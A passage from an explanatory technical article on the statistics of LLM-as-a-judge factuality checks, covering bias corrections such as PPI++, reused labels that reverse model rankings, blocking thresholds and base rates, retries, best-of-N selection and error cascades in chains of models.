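With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. Software chooses the λ that is expected to give the narrowest interval, which is about 0.62 for the example judge and a generator that is right 90% of the time. When J is close to 0, λ is too, so the estimate uses almost only the human labels. Rogan-Gladen would instead divide by a number close to 0, which magnifies every sampling error.

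*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. Its formulas give the following margins for the example judge with 200 randomly chosen labels and a very large set of judged answers.

| Method | 95% margin at 90% accuracy | 95% margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±4.2 points | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±4.5 points | ±6.0 points |
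| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.5 points | ±4.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.0 points | ±4.5 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that, with large random samples, the Rogan-Gladen estimator is always less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. They also show that, under the same conditions, no standard method is more precise than PPI++ for yes/no verdicts.

The difference was much larger with real judges. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two answers people preferred. Human votes on a random tenth of the data served as labels. The judges were poor at this task, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. Across 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. The Rogan-Gladen intervals covered so much of the range from 0% to 100% that they could contain the right answer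 and still give almost no information about where it was. The PPI++ intervals were also wide, because each split had fewer than 50 labels.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth:

effective labels = m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)]

Here m is the number of human labels, N is the total number of answers, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For the example judge and a generator that is right 90% of the time, ρ² is 0.46. With 200 labels and 10,000 answers, using the judge gives an estimate as precise as one from about 366 human labels alone. If the generator is right 99% of the time, ρ² falls to 0.10 and the equivalent number of labels falls to 222. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases, but most of the answers it rejects from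 the better generator are correct, so its verdicts are less informative.

Arawjo recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and advises against using one if it is below 0.2. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each generator, and the software won't report a corrected result with fewer than 15.

### What each method assumes

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the labelled claims and on the answers being scored, though the proportion of true claims can differ. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the average gap between the judge's verdicts and the human labels is the same in both sets, which random sampling ensures.

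In the worked example, the judge accepts 57.5% of a labelled set of 100 true and 100 false claims, 7.5 points more than the true share of 50%. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 7.5 points from the judge's 87.5% acceptance rate on the claims being scored and report 80%, when the true accuracy is 90%. Rogan-Gladen would give the correct 90%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that varied the share of true claims in the labelled set while keeping the judge's error rates constant.

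The correction makes a strong assumption that the judge's error rates are constant. Llama 3.3's specificity on legal claims, for example, depended heavily on the mix of false claims. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style and the type of prompt can also affect a judge. They suggest measuring its error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's score, and combining the results. This requires enough true and false labels in every group.

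A random sample of the generator's own answers avoids most of these problems because it contains the same mixture of claims as the full set. It is therefore the better choice for a one-off score, and PPI++ makes the best use of it. Most of these methods require the developer to choose the sample without looking at earlier results, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes extensions for developers who use existing labels to decide what to label next.

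### How reused labels can reverse a comparison

Reusing labels from one generator to correct another's score halves the labelling, but it works only if the judge has the same error rates on both. Suppose generator A is right 90% of the time and generator B 88%. The example judge has its usual error rates on B, but its sensitivity on A is 0.90 instead of 0.95, perhaps because A explains its answers in an unfamiliar way. The judge accepts 83% of A's answers and 86% of B's. Correcting both scores with B's error rates gives 84% for A and 88% for B, so B appears 4 points better than A even though it is 2 points worse.

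The correction cannot repair this error. When both generators share the same error rates in the formula, the corrected gap is simply

corrected gap = raw gap / J

If J is positive, this never changes which generator comes first. It only enlarges the difference, including one that points the wrong way.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates the problem with real models. Fiedler compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key showed whether each model had been right.

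Fiedler randomly assigned one-third of the questions to a labelled set for measuring the judges' error rates and used the other two-thirds to compare the models. For the shared correction, Fiedler used labels only for Qwen's answers, to simulate a company that has labels for its existing model and wants to test a new one without paying for more labels. The table shows the J values, which Fiedler measured separately for each model.

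| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers, mainly because they rejected more of the correct ones. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 4 also accepted only 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers, even though the two models are from the same family.

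In biology, 76.6% of Gemma 3's answers were actually correct, compared with 71.8% of Qwen's. The next table gives estimates of Gemma 3's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw accepted shares | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels for Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
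| Rogan-Gladen, labels for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, labels for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw scores already put the models in the wrong order, and the shared correction increased the error from 17.5 points to 37.8 with Mistral Large and from 16.3 to 26.6 with Gemma 4. With Mistral Large as judge, it estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 24.4%, which is 52 points too low. Fiedler derives a formula for the bias that comes from using model B's labels to correct model A:

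bias = [accuracy of A × difference in sensitivity − (1 − accuracy of A) × difference in specificity] / J on B

Each difference is the rate on A minus the rate on B. For the biology figures, the bias is about −46 points, so the reused labels explain most of the error.

Giving each model its own labels removed this bias, but the Rogan-Gladen intervals became too wide to show which model was better. PPI++, using the same total number of labels as the shared correction, ranked the models correctly, but its estimates of the lead were about three times the true value. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the intervals without moving the estimates much, and both narrower intervals excluded the true value.

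In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, with Gemma 3 ahead by 0.3 points. But the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 behind with the other, and neither interval included zero. This result is more worrying because the differences in J between the models were small enough to be due to chance, so a developer who tested for a difference in advance and found none could still have reported a false winner. PPI++ estimated gaps of less than one point, with intervals that included zero.

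The J values in this experiment may be unusually low because the judges assessed the reasoning, while the answer key recorded only whether the final letter was correct. If a model reached the right letter through faulty reasoning and the judge rejected the answer, that would count as a false rejection. Better judges and clearer criteria should reduce the problem, but any judge that is less accurate on one generator's answers than on another's can cause the same reversal.

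Even a judge that agrees closely with people can produce a false difference. Arawjo used six AI judges to score 860 essays on four topics, where trained human raters had found no significant difference between the topics. The judges' average scores had what is conventionally called "substantial" agreement with the human ratings. But the judges scored essays on one topic slightly too high and those on another slightly too low, and a standard test on their scores found a highly significant difference (p = 0.0002). After prediction-powered correction with 30 human-rated essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples, the overall result was significant 5% of the time, the rate expected from chance. These judges scored writing quality, but a factuality judge can have similar biases.

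### What a published score should state

Public bodies have started to issue guidance on automated tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) covers tests in which, as its introduction notes, a language model often does the scoring. Arawjo says that proposed guidance from Canada and the United States asks evaluators to report uncertainty and reduce judge errors, but that such calls often leave the choice of method to them. The checklists by Arawjo and Fiedler are more specific. Together with the results above, they suggest that a published factuality score should include:

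- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and whether the score measures factuality or groundedness;
- the raw accepted share and the number of answers judged;
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals and the number of true and false claims behind them;
- how the developer chose and labelled those claims, whether they came from the same generator, and confirmation that nobody used them to tune the prompt;
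- the corrected score, the method and the interval;
- for a comparison, the judge's error rates on each generator and the difference in J, with an interval.

A single agreement rate, such as the 75% that OpenAI reported for its GPT-5 grader, cannot replace sensitivity and specificity in these corrections.

The report should also say what the interval covers. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. The interval for the wider set is larger because it allows for the choice of questions, and two models that differ significantly on the benchmark may not differ significantly on the wider set. For a factuality score, either interval must also include the uncertainty from the labels.

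For the example judge, a complete result could read: "The judge accepted 87.5% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 200, two people independently labelled 180 true and 20 false. The judge accepted 171 of the true answers and 4 of the false ones. The corrected accuracy is 90% (PPI++, 95% interval 87% to 93%)." If J is low or differs between generators, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable result.

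## Letting the verdict block or release an answer

The corrections in the last section adjust a score for a generator's answers as a group, so they cannot help a chatbot that has to send or withhold one answer based on a single verdict.

### What a single verdict is worth

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers, the example judge checks all of them, and the system blocks every answer that the judge rejects.

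| Base rate | False answers released | False answers blocked | True answers blocked | Share of released answers that are false | Share of blocked answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 240 | 35 | 8.3% | 87% |
| 5% | 10 | 40 | 47.5 | 1.1% | 46% |
| 1% | 2 | 8 | 49.5 | 0.2% | 14% |

When 30% of answers are false, the check blocks about seven false answers for every true one. When 1% are false, it blocks about six true answers for every false one. Out of 1,000 answers, users then see 2 false ones instead of 10 but lose about 50 correct ones. The judge is equally accurate in every row, but a better generator produces more true answers for it to block by mistake and fewer false ones for it to catch.

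Most blocked answers are true whenever the base rate is below

(1 − sensitivity) / (1 − sensitivity + specificity)

which is 0.05/0.85 = 5.9% for the example judge. A developer who upgrades the generator and keeps the old judge can cross this line without noticing. For 87% of blocked answers to be false at a base rate of 1%, the judge would have to wrongly reject only about one true answer in 850, instead of one in 20. Its specificity may also fall, if the mistakes that a stronger generator still makes are the subtle ones.

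### How often current generators are wrong

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports error rates on prompts that represent real ChatGPT conversations, as graded by a model with web access. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, including finance and law. OpenAI gave the overall figures only in a chart. The news site Aigazine puts them at 0.8% of claims wrong and 5.8% of replies with at least one major error.

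Outside testers have found much higher error rates on questions they chose themselves. In October 2026, Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots on behalf of a nonprofit. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's reporting, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten, though Anthropic and OpenAI dispute parts of the findings. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports a study in which major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases.

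The next table applies the example judge to each of these rates.

| Material | Base rate | Share of released items that are false | Share of blocked items that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, single claims | 0.8% | 0.2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, replies with a major error | 5.8% | 1.3% | 50% |
| Seven chatbots, voting logistics | 13.9% | 3.3% | 72% |
| Major models, financial questions | 57% | 22% | 95% |

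A developer shouldn't copy a base rate from someone else's test. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the release of GPT-5, GPT-5 Thinking got 4.5% of claims wrong and made a major error in 4.8% of replies. Aigazine's figures for the same model four months later are 1.1% and 7.3%. The two rates moved in opposite directions, perhaps because the prompts, the grader or the model version changed. The grader is also a judge, and OpenAI acknowledges that the models it uses to find errors can make them too.

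OpenAI's reports on its newer models cover only prompts chosen to be difficult. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives a factual error rate roughly 60% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant, but OpenAI warns that the underlying rates do not reflect ordinary use. It gives a similar warning for GPT-6 Astra. If the same reduction did hold in ordinary use, a base rate of 5% would fall to 2%, and the share of the example judge's rejections that are correct would fall from 46% to 25%.

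### Long replies

Many systems split a reply into claims and block the whole reply if the judge rejects any of them. If the judge's errors are independent, it blocks an entirely true reply of n claims with probability

1 − sensitivityⁿ

For the example judge and a reply of 20 true claims, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

| Claims in the reply | Entirely true replies blocked | Replies with one false claim blocked | J for whole replies |
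|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 23% | 84% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 40% | 87% | 0.47 |
| 20 | 64% | 92% | 0.28 |

The check catches slightly more bad replies as they get longer, mostly because it wrongly rejects one of the true claims around the false one. J for a whole reply is the judge's J for a single claim multiplied by sensitivityⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of claims, so it shrinks with every extra claim.

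The four models in OpenAI's chart averaged about six to eight correct claims per reply. At those lengths, the example judge would block 26% to 34% of entirely correct replies. Newer models can also make more claims per reply. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's replies contained an error only 3% less often than GPT-5.4's, even though its individual claims improved much more, because it made more claims per reply.

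Real errors tend to cluster in the same replies, so the judge blocks fewer true replies than it would if its errors were independent. For instance, if a search returns the wrong document, the judge may reject every claim in one reply and none in the next. In the extreme case, where the judge rejects either all the claims in a true reply or none, it would block only 5% of true replies.

A developer could block a reply only when the judge rejects at least two claims. With 20 claims and independent errors, the example judge would then block 26% of entirely true replies, but only 55% of those with one false claim. J stays at 0.28, so the rule blocks fewer true replies but releases more replies with a false claim. Judging the whole reply at once avoids accumulating errors across separate verdicts, but the judge then has to notice a single wrong detail in the full text. In Godbole and Jia's test,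 GPT-4-turbo accepted 71% of the unsupported news summaries, which were only about three sentences long.

Removing only the rejected claims usually loses less correct information than blocking the whole reply. A reply of 20 true claims would lose one claim on average, and a false claim would be removed 80% of the time. This suits a list of separate facts better than a set of instructions, where a missing step or warning could make the rest dangerous. If the system has to block whole replies, the judge could wrongly reject only about one true claim in 390 to keep the system from blocking more than 5% of replies with 20 true claims.

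### What a score threshold controls

Some judges return a score, which lets the developer choose how strict the check should be. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes one such check in the company's Guardrails toolkit. A model searches the developer's documents and, if the text contains a claim that they contradict or do not support, returns a flag with a confidence between 0 and 1. OpenAI suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7, then raising it towards 0.8 or 0.9 to avoid borderline flags or lowering it towards 0.6 to catch subtler errors.

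Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a similar check, but its score runs in the opposite direction. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a grounding score that is high when the source supports the reply. The system blocks replies that score below a threshold, which the developer can set from 0 to 0.99. Raising the threshold makes Amazon's check stricter and OpenAI's more lenient. AWS also suggests 0.7 as a starting point for some uses, but that threshold has a different meaning in each system. In neither does it mean that 70% of blocked answers are false, because that share depends on the base rate.

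To compare thresholds, a developer runs the judge on labelled claims and plots an ROC curve, which shows the share of false claims caught against the share of true claims wrongly flagged, with one point per threshold. A stricter threshold moves the system along the curve, catching more false claims but also wrongly flagging more true ones. A better judge has a higher curve. The area under the curve is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. It is 0.5 for a judge that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect judge.

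OpenAI tested its check on 300 statements about Microsoft, Oracle and Ford, using 15 of the companies' financial filings as the documents. Half of the statements were contradicted or unsupported. OpenAI reports precision, the share of flagged statements that really were bad, at thresholds that catch at least 80%, 90% or 95% of them. That precision applies only when half of all statements are bad. To convert it, the developer multiplies odds:

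odds that a flagged answer is false = precision / (1 − precision) × base rate / (1 − base rate)

The table does this for the 95% setting.

| Model | Area under the curve | Precision in OpenAI's test | Precision at a 5% base rate | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 0.934 | 77.0% | 15.0% | 3.3% |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.876 | 78.9% | 16.4% | 3.6% |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.870 | 78.5% | 16.1% | 3.6% |
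| gpt-5 | 0.854 | 67.0% | 9.7% | 2.0% |

With the default model and a base rate of 5%, the check would catch about 48 of the 50 false answers in every 1,000 and block about 240 true ones. Newer models may do better than these 2025 ones, but the conversion applies to any precision figure from a balanced test. The area under the curve isn't enough to choose a judge, because the model with the largest area in the table, gpt-5-mini, was no more precise than the default at this setting.

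A threshold may also give the developer less control than it appears to. The precision of gpt-4.1 was 78.5% at all three thresholds, probably because the model gives only a few different confidence scores. Raising such a model's threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 could change nothing, or could release many more answers at once. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* computes the same measures from a developer's own labelled data, so the developer can check for this before choosing a threshold.

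### Weighing the costs

The best point on the curve depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The expected cost per answer is

base rate × false acceptance rate × cost of releasing a false answer + (1 − base rate) × false rejection rate × cost of blocking a true answer

Suppose the example judge can use three thresholds, and its usual error rates come from the middle one. The lenient threshold accepts 40% of false answers and rejects 1% of true ones, while the strict threshold accepts 5% and rejects 20%. Two chatbots use this judge, each with a 5% base rate of false answers. One gives drug doses, and its developer decides that releasing a wrong dose is 100 times as bad as blocking a correct one and sending the user to a pharmacist. The other answers film trivia, where the two errors are equally bad. The table gives the total harm per 1,000 answers, counting each blocked true answer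 as 1.

| Setting | False answers released | True answers blocked | Cost for drug doses | Cost for film trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50 | 0 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Lenient | 20 | 9.5 | 2,010 | 29.5 |
| Usual | 10 | 47.5 | 1,048 | 57.5 |
| Strict | 2.5 | 190 | 440 | 192.5 |
| Block everything | 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 |

The strict threshold is best for drug doses and the lenient one for trivia. The usual threshold is a bad choice for both. For trivia it costs more than having no check, and for drug doses it costs more than refusing every question. An answer is worth releasing only if the probability that it is false is below

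cost of blocking a true answer / (cost of blocking a true answer + cost of releasing a false one)

For drug doses this limit is 1/101, or just under 1%. At the usual threshold, 1.1% of accepted answers are false, which is slightly above the limit.

The developer has to judge how the harm of releasing a false answer compares with the harm of blocking a true one, and the subject alone does not determine this. Blocking a true answer can be dangerous in medicine too, for example when the answer tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. Separate thresholds for different kinds of medical question would handle this better than one strict setting. The right threshold also depends on how often the generator's answers are false, so a new generator needs a new threshold even if the judge and the harms stay the same.

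### Changes that make a threshold out of date

OpenAI repeated its test with document stores of different sizes, from 3 filings (1 MB) to a 105 MB collection padded with other financial documents. For the default model, the area under the curve fell from 0.914 with the smallest store to 0.802 with the largest. The precision figures imply that, when set to catch 95% of bad statements, the model wrongly flagged about 17% of acceptable statements with the smallest store and about 37% with the largest. OpenAI attributes this to searches of large stores returning passages that resemble the claim but have no bearing on it.

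The effect differed between models. The area for gpt-5-mini fell only from 0.939 to 0.909. OpenAI describes gpt-5 as getting significantly worse at larger sizes, but its own figures show a dip at 11 MB and the best result of all at 105 MB. With 150 statements of each kind, small differences could be due to chance, though the default model's decline is too large for that. A company that tunes its threshold on a pilot set of documents and then adds thousands more may therefore end up with a much worse check without changing the judge.

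Settings can also change what a score means. Amazon's check has two tiers. In the Classic tier, anything the source does not state lowers the score, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. The Standard tier allows for both. The same reply can score differently in each, so AWS advises developers to retest their thresholds on their own data before switching. Developers can also switch by accident, because updating a Standard-tier check without specifying the tier returns it to Classic, where a threshold tuned for Standard scores would then apply.

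### Blocking, warning or only recording

When the judge rejects an answer, the system can still send it with a warning, ask the generator for another answer, or pass the question to a person. NVIDIA offers the warning option for its consistency check.

A warning preserves the true answers that blocking would lose, but it also lets every false answer through and relies on users to respond sensibly. At a base rate of 1%, 86% of the example judge's warnings would be on true answers, so users who checked a few would have good reason to ignore the rest. Warnings make more sense when the base rate is high enough for most of them to be right and the user can easily look up the answer. Blocking is better when the user may act on the answer immediately or cannot check it.

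Amazon's check can also return its result without acting on it. Before turning on blocking, a developer can use this setting to see which answers the check would have blocked in real traffic and have people label a sample of them.

A verdict can block an answer only if it arrives before the user has read the answer. Many chatbots stream their replies, displaying words as the generator produces them. AWS warns that its check may mark a streamed reply as irrelevant only after the user has received all of it. A developer who needs to block such replies has to hold them back until the check finishes, which makes users wait.

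### When the judge gives no verdict

That wait can be long. In OpenAI's test, the default model's median check took 7 seconds, but 5% took more than 43 seconds. For gpt-5, the median was 34 seconds, and 5% of checks took almost nine minutes or longer. A chatbot needs a time limit for these checks, and some will exceed it. Others will fail because the judge's output is empty or unreadable.

The system also needs a rule for answers that get no verdict. Suppose 5% of checks produce none, for true and false answers alike. If the system releases those answers, the example judge's effective false acceptance rate rises from 20% to 24%. If it blocks them, the effective false rejection rate almost doubles, from 5% to 9.75%. Missing verdicts are probably more common on long or difficult answers, which take more time to check, so releasing answers without a verdict would let through those that most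 need checking.

NVIDIA and OpenAI chose opposite rules. A reasoning model used as a judge can reach its output token limit while still reasoning and never write yes or no. When this happens in NVIDIA's fact-checking step, the toolkit returns a score of 0.0 and blocks the reply. NVIDIA says the step needs this rule because its scoring code would otherwise accept empty output. The default limit is 1,024 tokens, so developers who use a reasoning model should set one that covers both the reasoning and the verdict. Otherwise the check may block good replies because the judge ran out of tokens.

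In OpenAI's toolkit, if the judge model returns malformed output, the check reports that it did not flag the text, with a confidence of 0.0. OpenAI calls this a "safe default", but a system that reads only the flag would release an answer nobody has checked. The result also includes an error message, so a developer can write code that looks for the message and blocks the answer or marks it as unchecked.

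The offline test should follow whichever rule the developer chooses. Leaving out claims the judge gave no verdict on would make the measured error rates lower than the live system's.

### What a "checked" label tells users

A system that releases an accepted answer may also label it "checked" or "verified". With the example judge, 3.3% of the labeled answers about voting would be false at the base rate above, and 22% of the labeled financial answers would be false. Users cannot tell this difference from the label, since it reflects only the verdict.

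A label can also do harm by discouraging users from checking for themselves. Suppose that users who see no label catch some share of false answers and, in the worst case, users who see the label stop checking and catch none. The label would then mislead more people than having no judge whenever users alone would have caught a larger share of false answers than the judge does. The example judge catches 80%, which few groups of users would reach. Llama 3.3 catches only 51% of legal claims with missing support, and lawyers who normally read the decisions they cite might well do better than that.

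Many labels also imply more than the judge tested. AWS describes its grounding check as testing whether a reply is "factually accurate based on the source", but a label that says only "factually accurate" omits that the reply was checked against a source, which can be outdated. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it reports that many answers were accurate, but that chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or applied one UK nation's rules to the whole country. If a groundedness judge's source gave last year's benefit rates, a reply that repeated them would be labelled "factually accurate" even though the amount was wrong.

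A more accurate label would name the source the judge compared the answer with, such as "Matches our returns policy of 3 March", and link to the passage. It would also distinguish answers that passed from those the system never checked, since a chatbot built with a toolkit such as NVIDIA's may check only some of its replies.

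## Repeated attempts, chains of models and stored data

Many systems do more than block the answers a judge rejects. After a rejection, they have the generator produce another answer, and after an acceptance, they pass the answer to another model or save it. Repeated attempts give a false claim several chances to pass, and once it has passed, later steps may never check it again.

### Retrying until an answer passes

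The example judge rejects a false answer 80% of the time. If the generator gives five false answers to the same question and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. With ten false answers, the chance is 89%. If the judge always failed on the same questions, the chance would stay at 20%, so the true chance is usually between 20% and the figure for independent errors.

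Most of the damage occurs on questions the generator cannot answer. Suppose the generator is always right on 900 of 1,000 questions and always wrong on the other 100, and the system retries after each rejection.

| Attempts allowed | True answers released | False answers released | Share of released answers that are false | Share false among answers that pass on the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
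| 1 | 855 | 20 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 898 | 36 | 3.9% | 27% |
| 3 | 900 | 49 | 5.1% | 86% |
| 5 | 900 | 67 | 7.0% | 99.9% |

The second attempt is arguably worthwhile, since it recovers 43 true answers and lets through 16 false ones. The third recovers only 2 true answers and lets through 13 false ones. Each rejection makes it more likely that the generator can't answer the question, so the judge's approval is much weaker evidence of a true answer on the third attempt than on the first.

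Most questions fall between these extremes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a generator that answers a question correctly with probability p and gets N attempts, where the system picks at random from the accepted answers:

probability of releasing a correct answer = (a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

Here a is sensitivity × p, the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the probability that the judge accepts an attempt, whether or not it is correct. With the example judge and a generator that is right half the time, the result is 47.5% for one attempt and 81% for five, and more attempts can't raise it above a/s = 82.6%. If the generator is right only 10% of the time, that limit is 34.5%.

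The term (1 − s)ᴺ is the probability that the judge rejects every attempt. Rautenberg and Schippkus call this a failure and prove that it becomes exponentially rarer with more attempts. But when the generator cannot answer the question, rejecting every attempt is the only good outcome.

The ceiling applies to any imperfect check. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) for software tests that some faulty programs pass. More attempts cannot lower the rate at which such a test accepts a faulty program. When they counted the harm from false acceptances, the best number of attempts was often below ten. A check can also miss a larger share of a better generator's errors. In Iyengar's analysis of one set of coding problems, the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o.

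Retries still help when the generator is right reasonably often. In the example above, a system with no judge would be right 50% of the time, while one with the judge and five attempts would be right 81% of the time. Retries can also make a check useful when it would do harm on its own. Iyengar examined a software agent whose first attempt fixed 32.5% of the reported bugs. Blocking every fix that a judge scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good fixes and the agent had no second try. The best plan used no check when the agent had one attempt, a lenient threshold when it had two, and a stricter one when it had four or more. A threshold that suits a system that only blocks answers may therefore be wrong for one that retries.

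It also helps to change something between attempts. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first answers from memory. If the answer scores below a threshold, the system searches trusted sources and tries again, then searches the wider web, and finally returns an apology. Each new attempt uses new evidence, and the number of attempts is limited. Another model rated this system's answers above the generator's unaided ones in 62% of valid comparisons. But some false answers still passed because the question contained a mistake. When asked about Lionel Messi's second World Cup win, the system found reports of his 2022 win and confirmed it as the second, though he had won only one.

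### Choosing the best-scored answer

A system can instead generate many answers and keep the one the judge scores highest. A score depends partly on how good the answer is and partly on the judge's error, so the judge often overrates the winning answer. If a judge gives a perfect score to 2% of wrong answers, the chance that at least one wrong answer gets a perfect score is 28% among 16 wrong answers and 87% among 100.

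Correct answers can also get a perfect score. Iyengar proves that, as the number of answers grows, the chance that the chosen answer is correct approaches the share of correct answers among those with a perfect score. If the same judge gives a perfect score to 30% of correct answers, that share is 94% when half of the generator's answers are correct, but 44% when only one in 20 is.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the effect on code. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judged them without running them. With a single program per problem, the judge passed about 47% of the programs, but only 27% were correct. When the judge chose its favourite of the 16, it passed about 88% of those favourites, but only 29% were correct. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the gap between the judged and real pass rates for the favourites was 38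 points instead of 59, and it fell to 23 when that judge had to write its own solution first. The same instruction made the smaller judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

An ordinary offline test may not reveal this weakness. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used GPT-5 to score answers to 5,000 prompts for general quality. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts in how good their answers generally were, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to one prompt. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest out of four captured 21% of the gain that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one.

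Part of the problem was that GPT-5 gave identical scores to two answers to the same prompt 67% of the time. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking it to compare them directly raised the captured gain from 21% to 61%. The test included some very easy pairs, and the benefit was less consistent with four answers. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) similarly found that judges of AI research agents were less accurate at picking the one sound piece of work from a group than at comparing it with a single flawed alternative.

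Selection can still work well. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the answer the judge picked from four scored 7.8 points higher on average than a single answer, and the answer it picked from 40 scored 17.2 points higher. These judges had rubrics listing what a good answer should contain, whereas Zhou's judges had only the problem and the program. A language model also graded the chosen answers, so some of the gain could come from mistakes it shared with the judges.

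How well a selection method works also depends on the subject matter. Iyengar tested a score that combines several judges and other scoring models. On competition mathematics, the answer with the highest combined score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for an answer picked from those that judges accepted. On GPQA's hard science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, worse than relying on a single judge's yes or no (46% to 49%). A developer therefore needs to test the whole selection procedure on labelled questions, with as many answers per question as the live system will generate.

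### How an error changes along a chain

In a chain of models, each model works from the previous one's output, so the final result may depend on many accepted claims. When 10% of the claims being judged are false, 2.3% of the claims the example judge accepts are false. If a conclusion needs ten accepted claims to be true and the errors are independent, there is a 21% chance that at least one of the ten is false.

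Errors in a chain can also become harder to see. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) describes chains that start from something false, but where each later step is coherent with the one before and a low-confidence output turns into a high-confidence one. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) allows that errors may instead fade or disappear as later models rework the text.

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tracked errors through a chain of four GPT-4o-mini instances that wrote financial reports. The researcher extracted figures from company filings, the analyst calculated changes and ratios, the writer turned these into 300 to 500 words of prose, and the reviewer checked that the result was consistent. Only the researcher was given the filings.

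The experimenters planted 346 errors in the researcher's output for 140 questions. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two detectors then checked the text after every stage. A GPT-4o judge with no sources looked for suspicious claims by reasoning alone, and a program compared the numbers with the true figures.

| Text examined | GPT-4o judge | Number-matching program | Caught by at least one |
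|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
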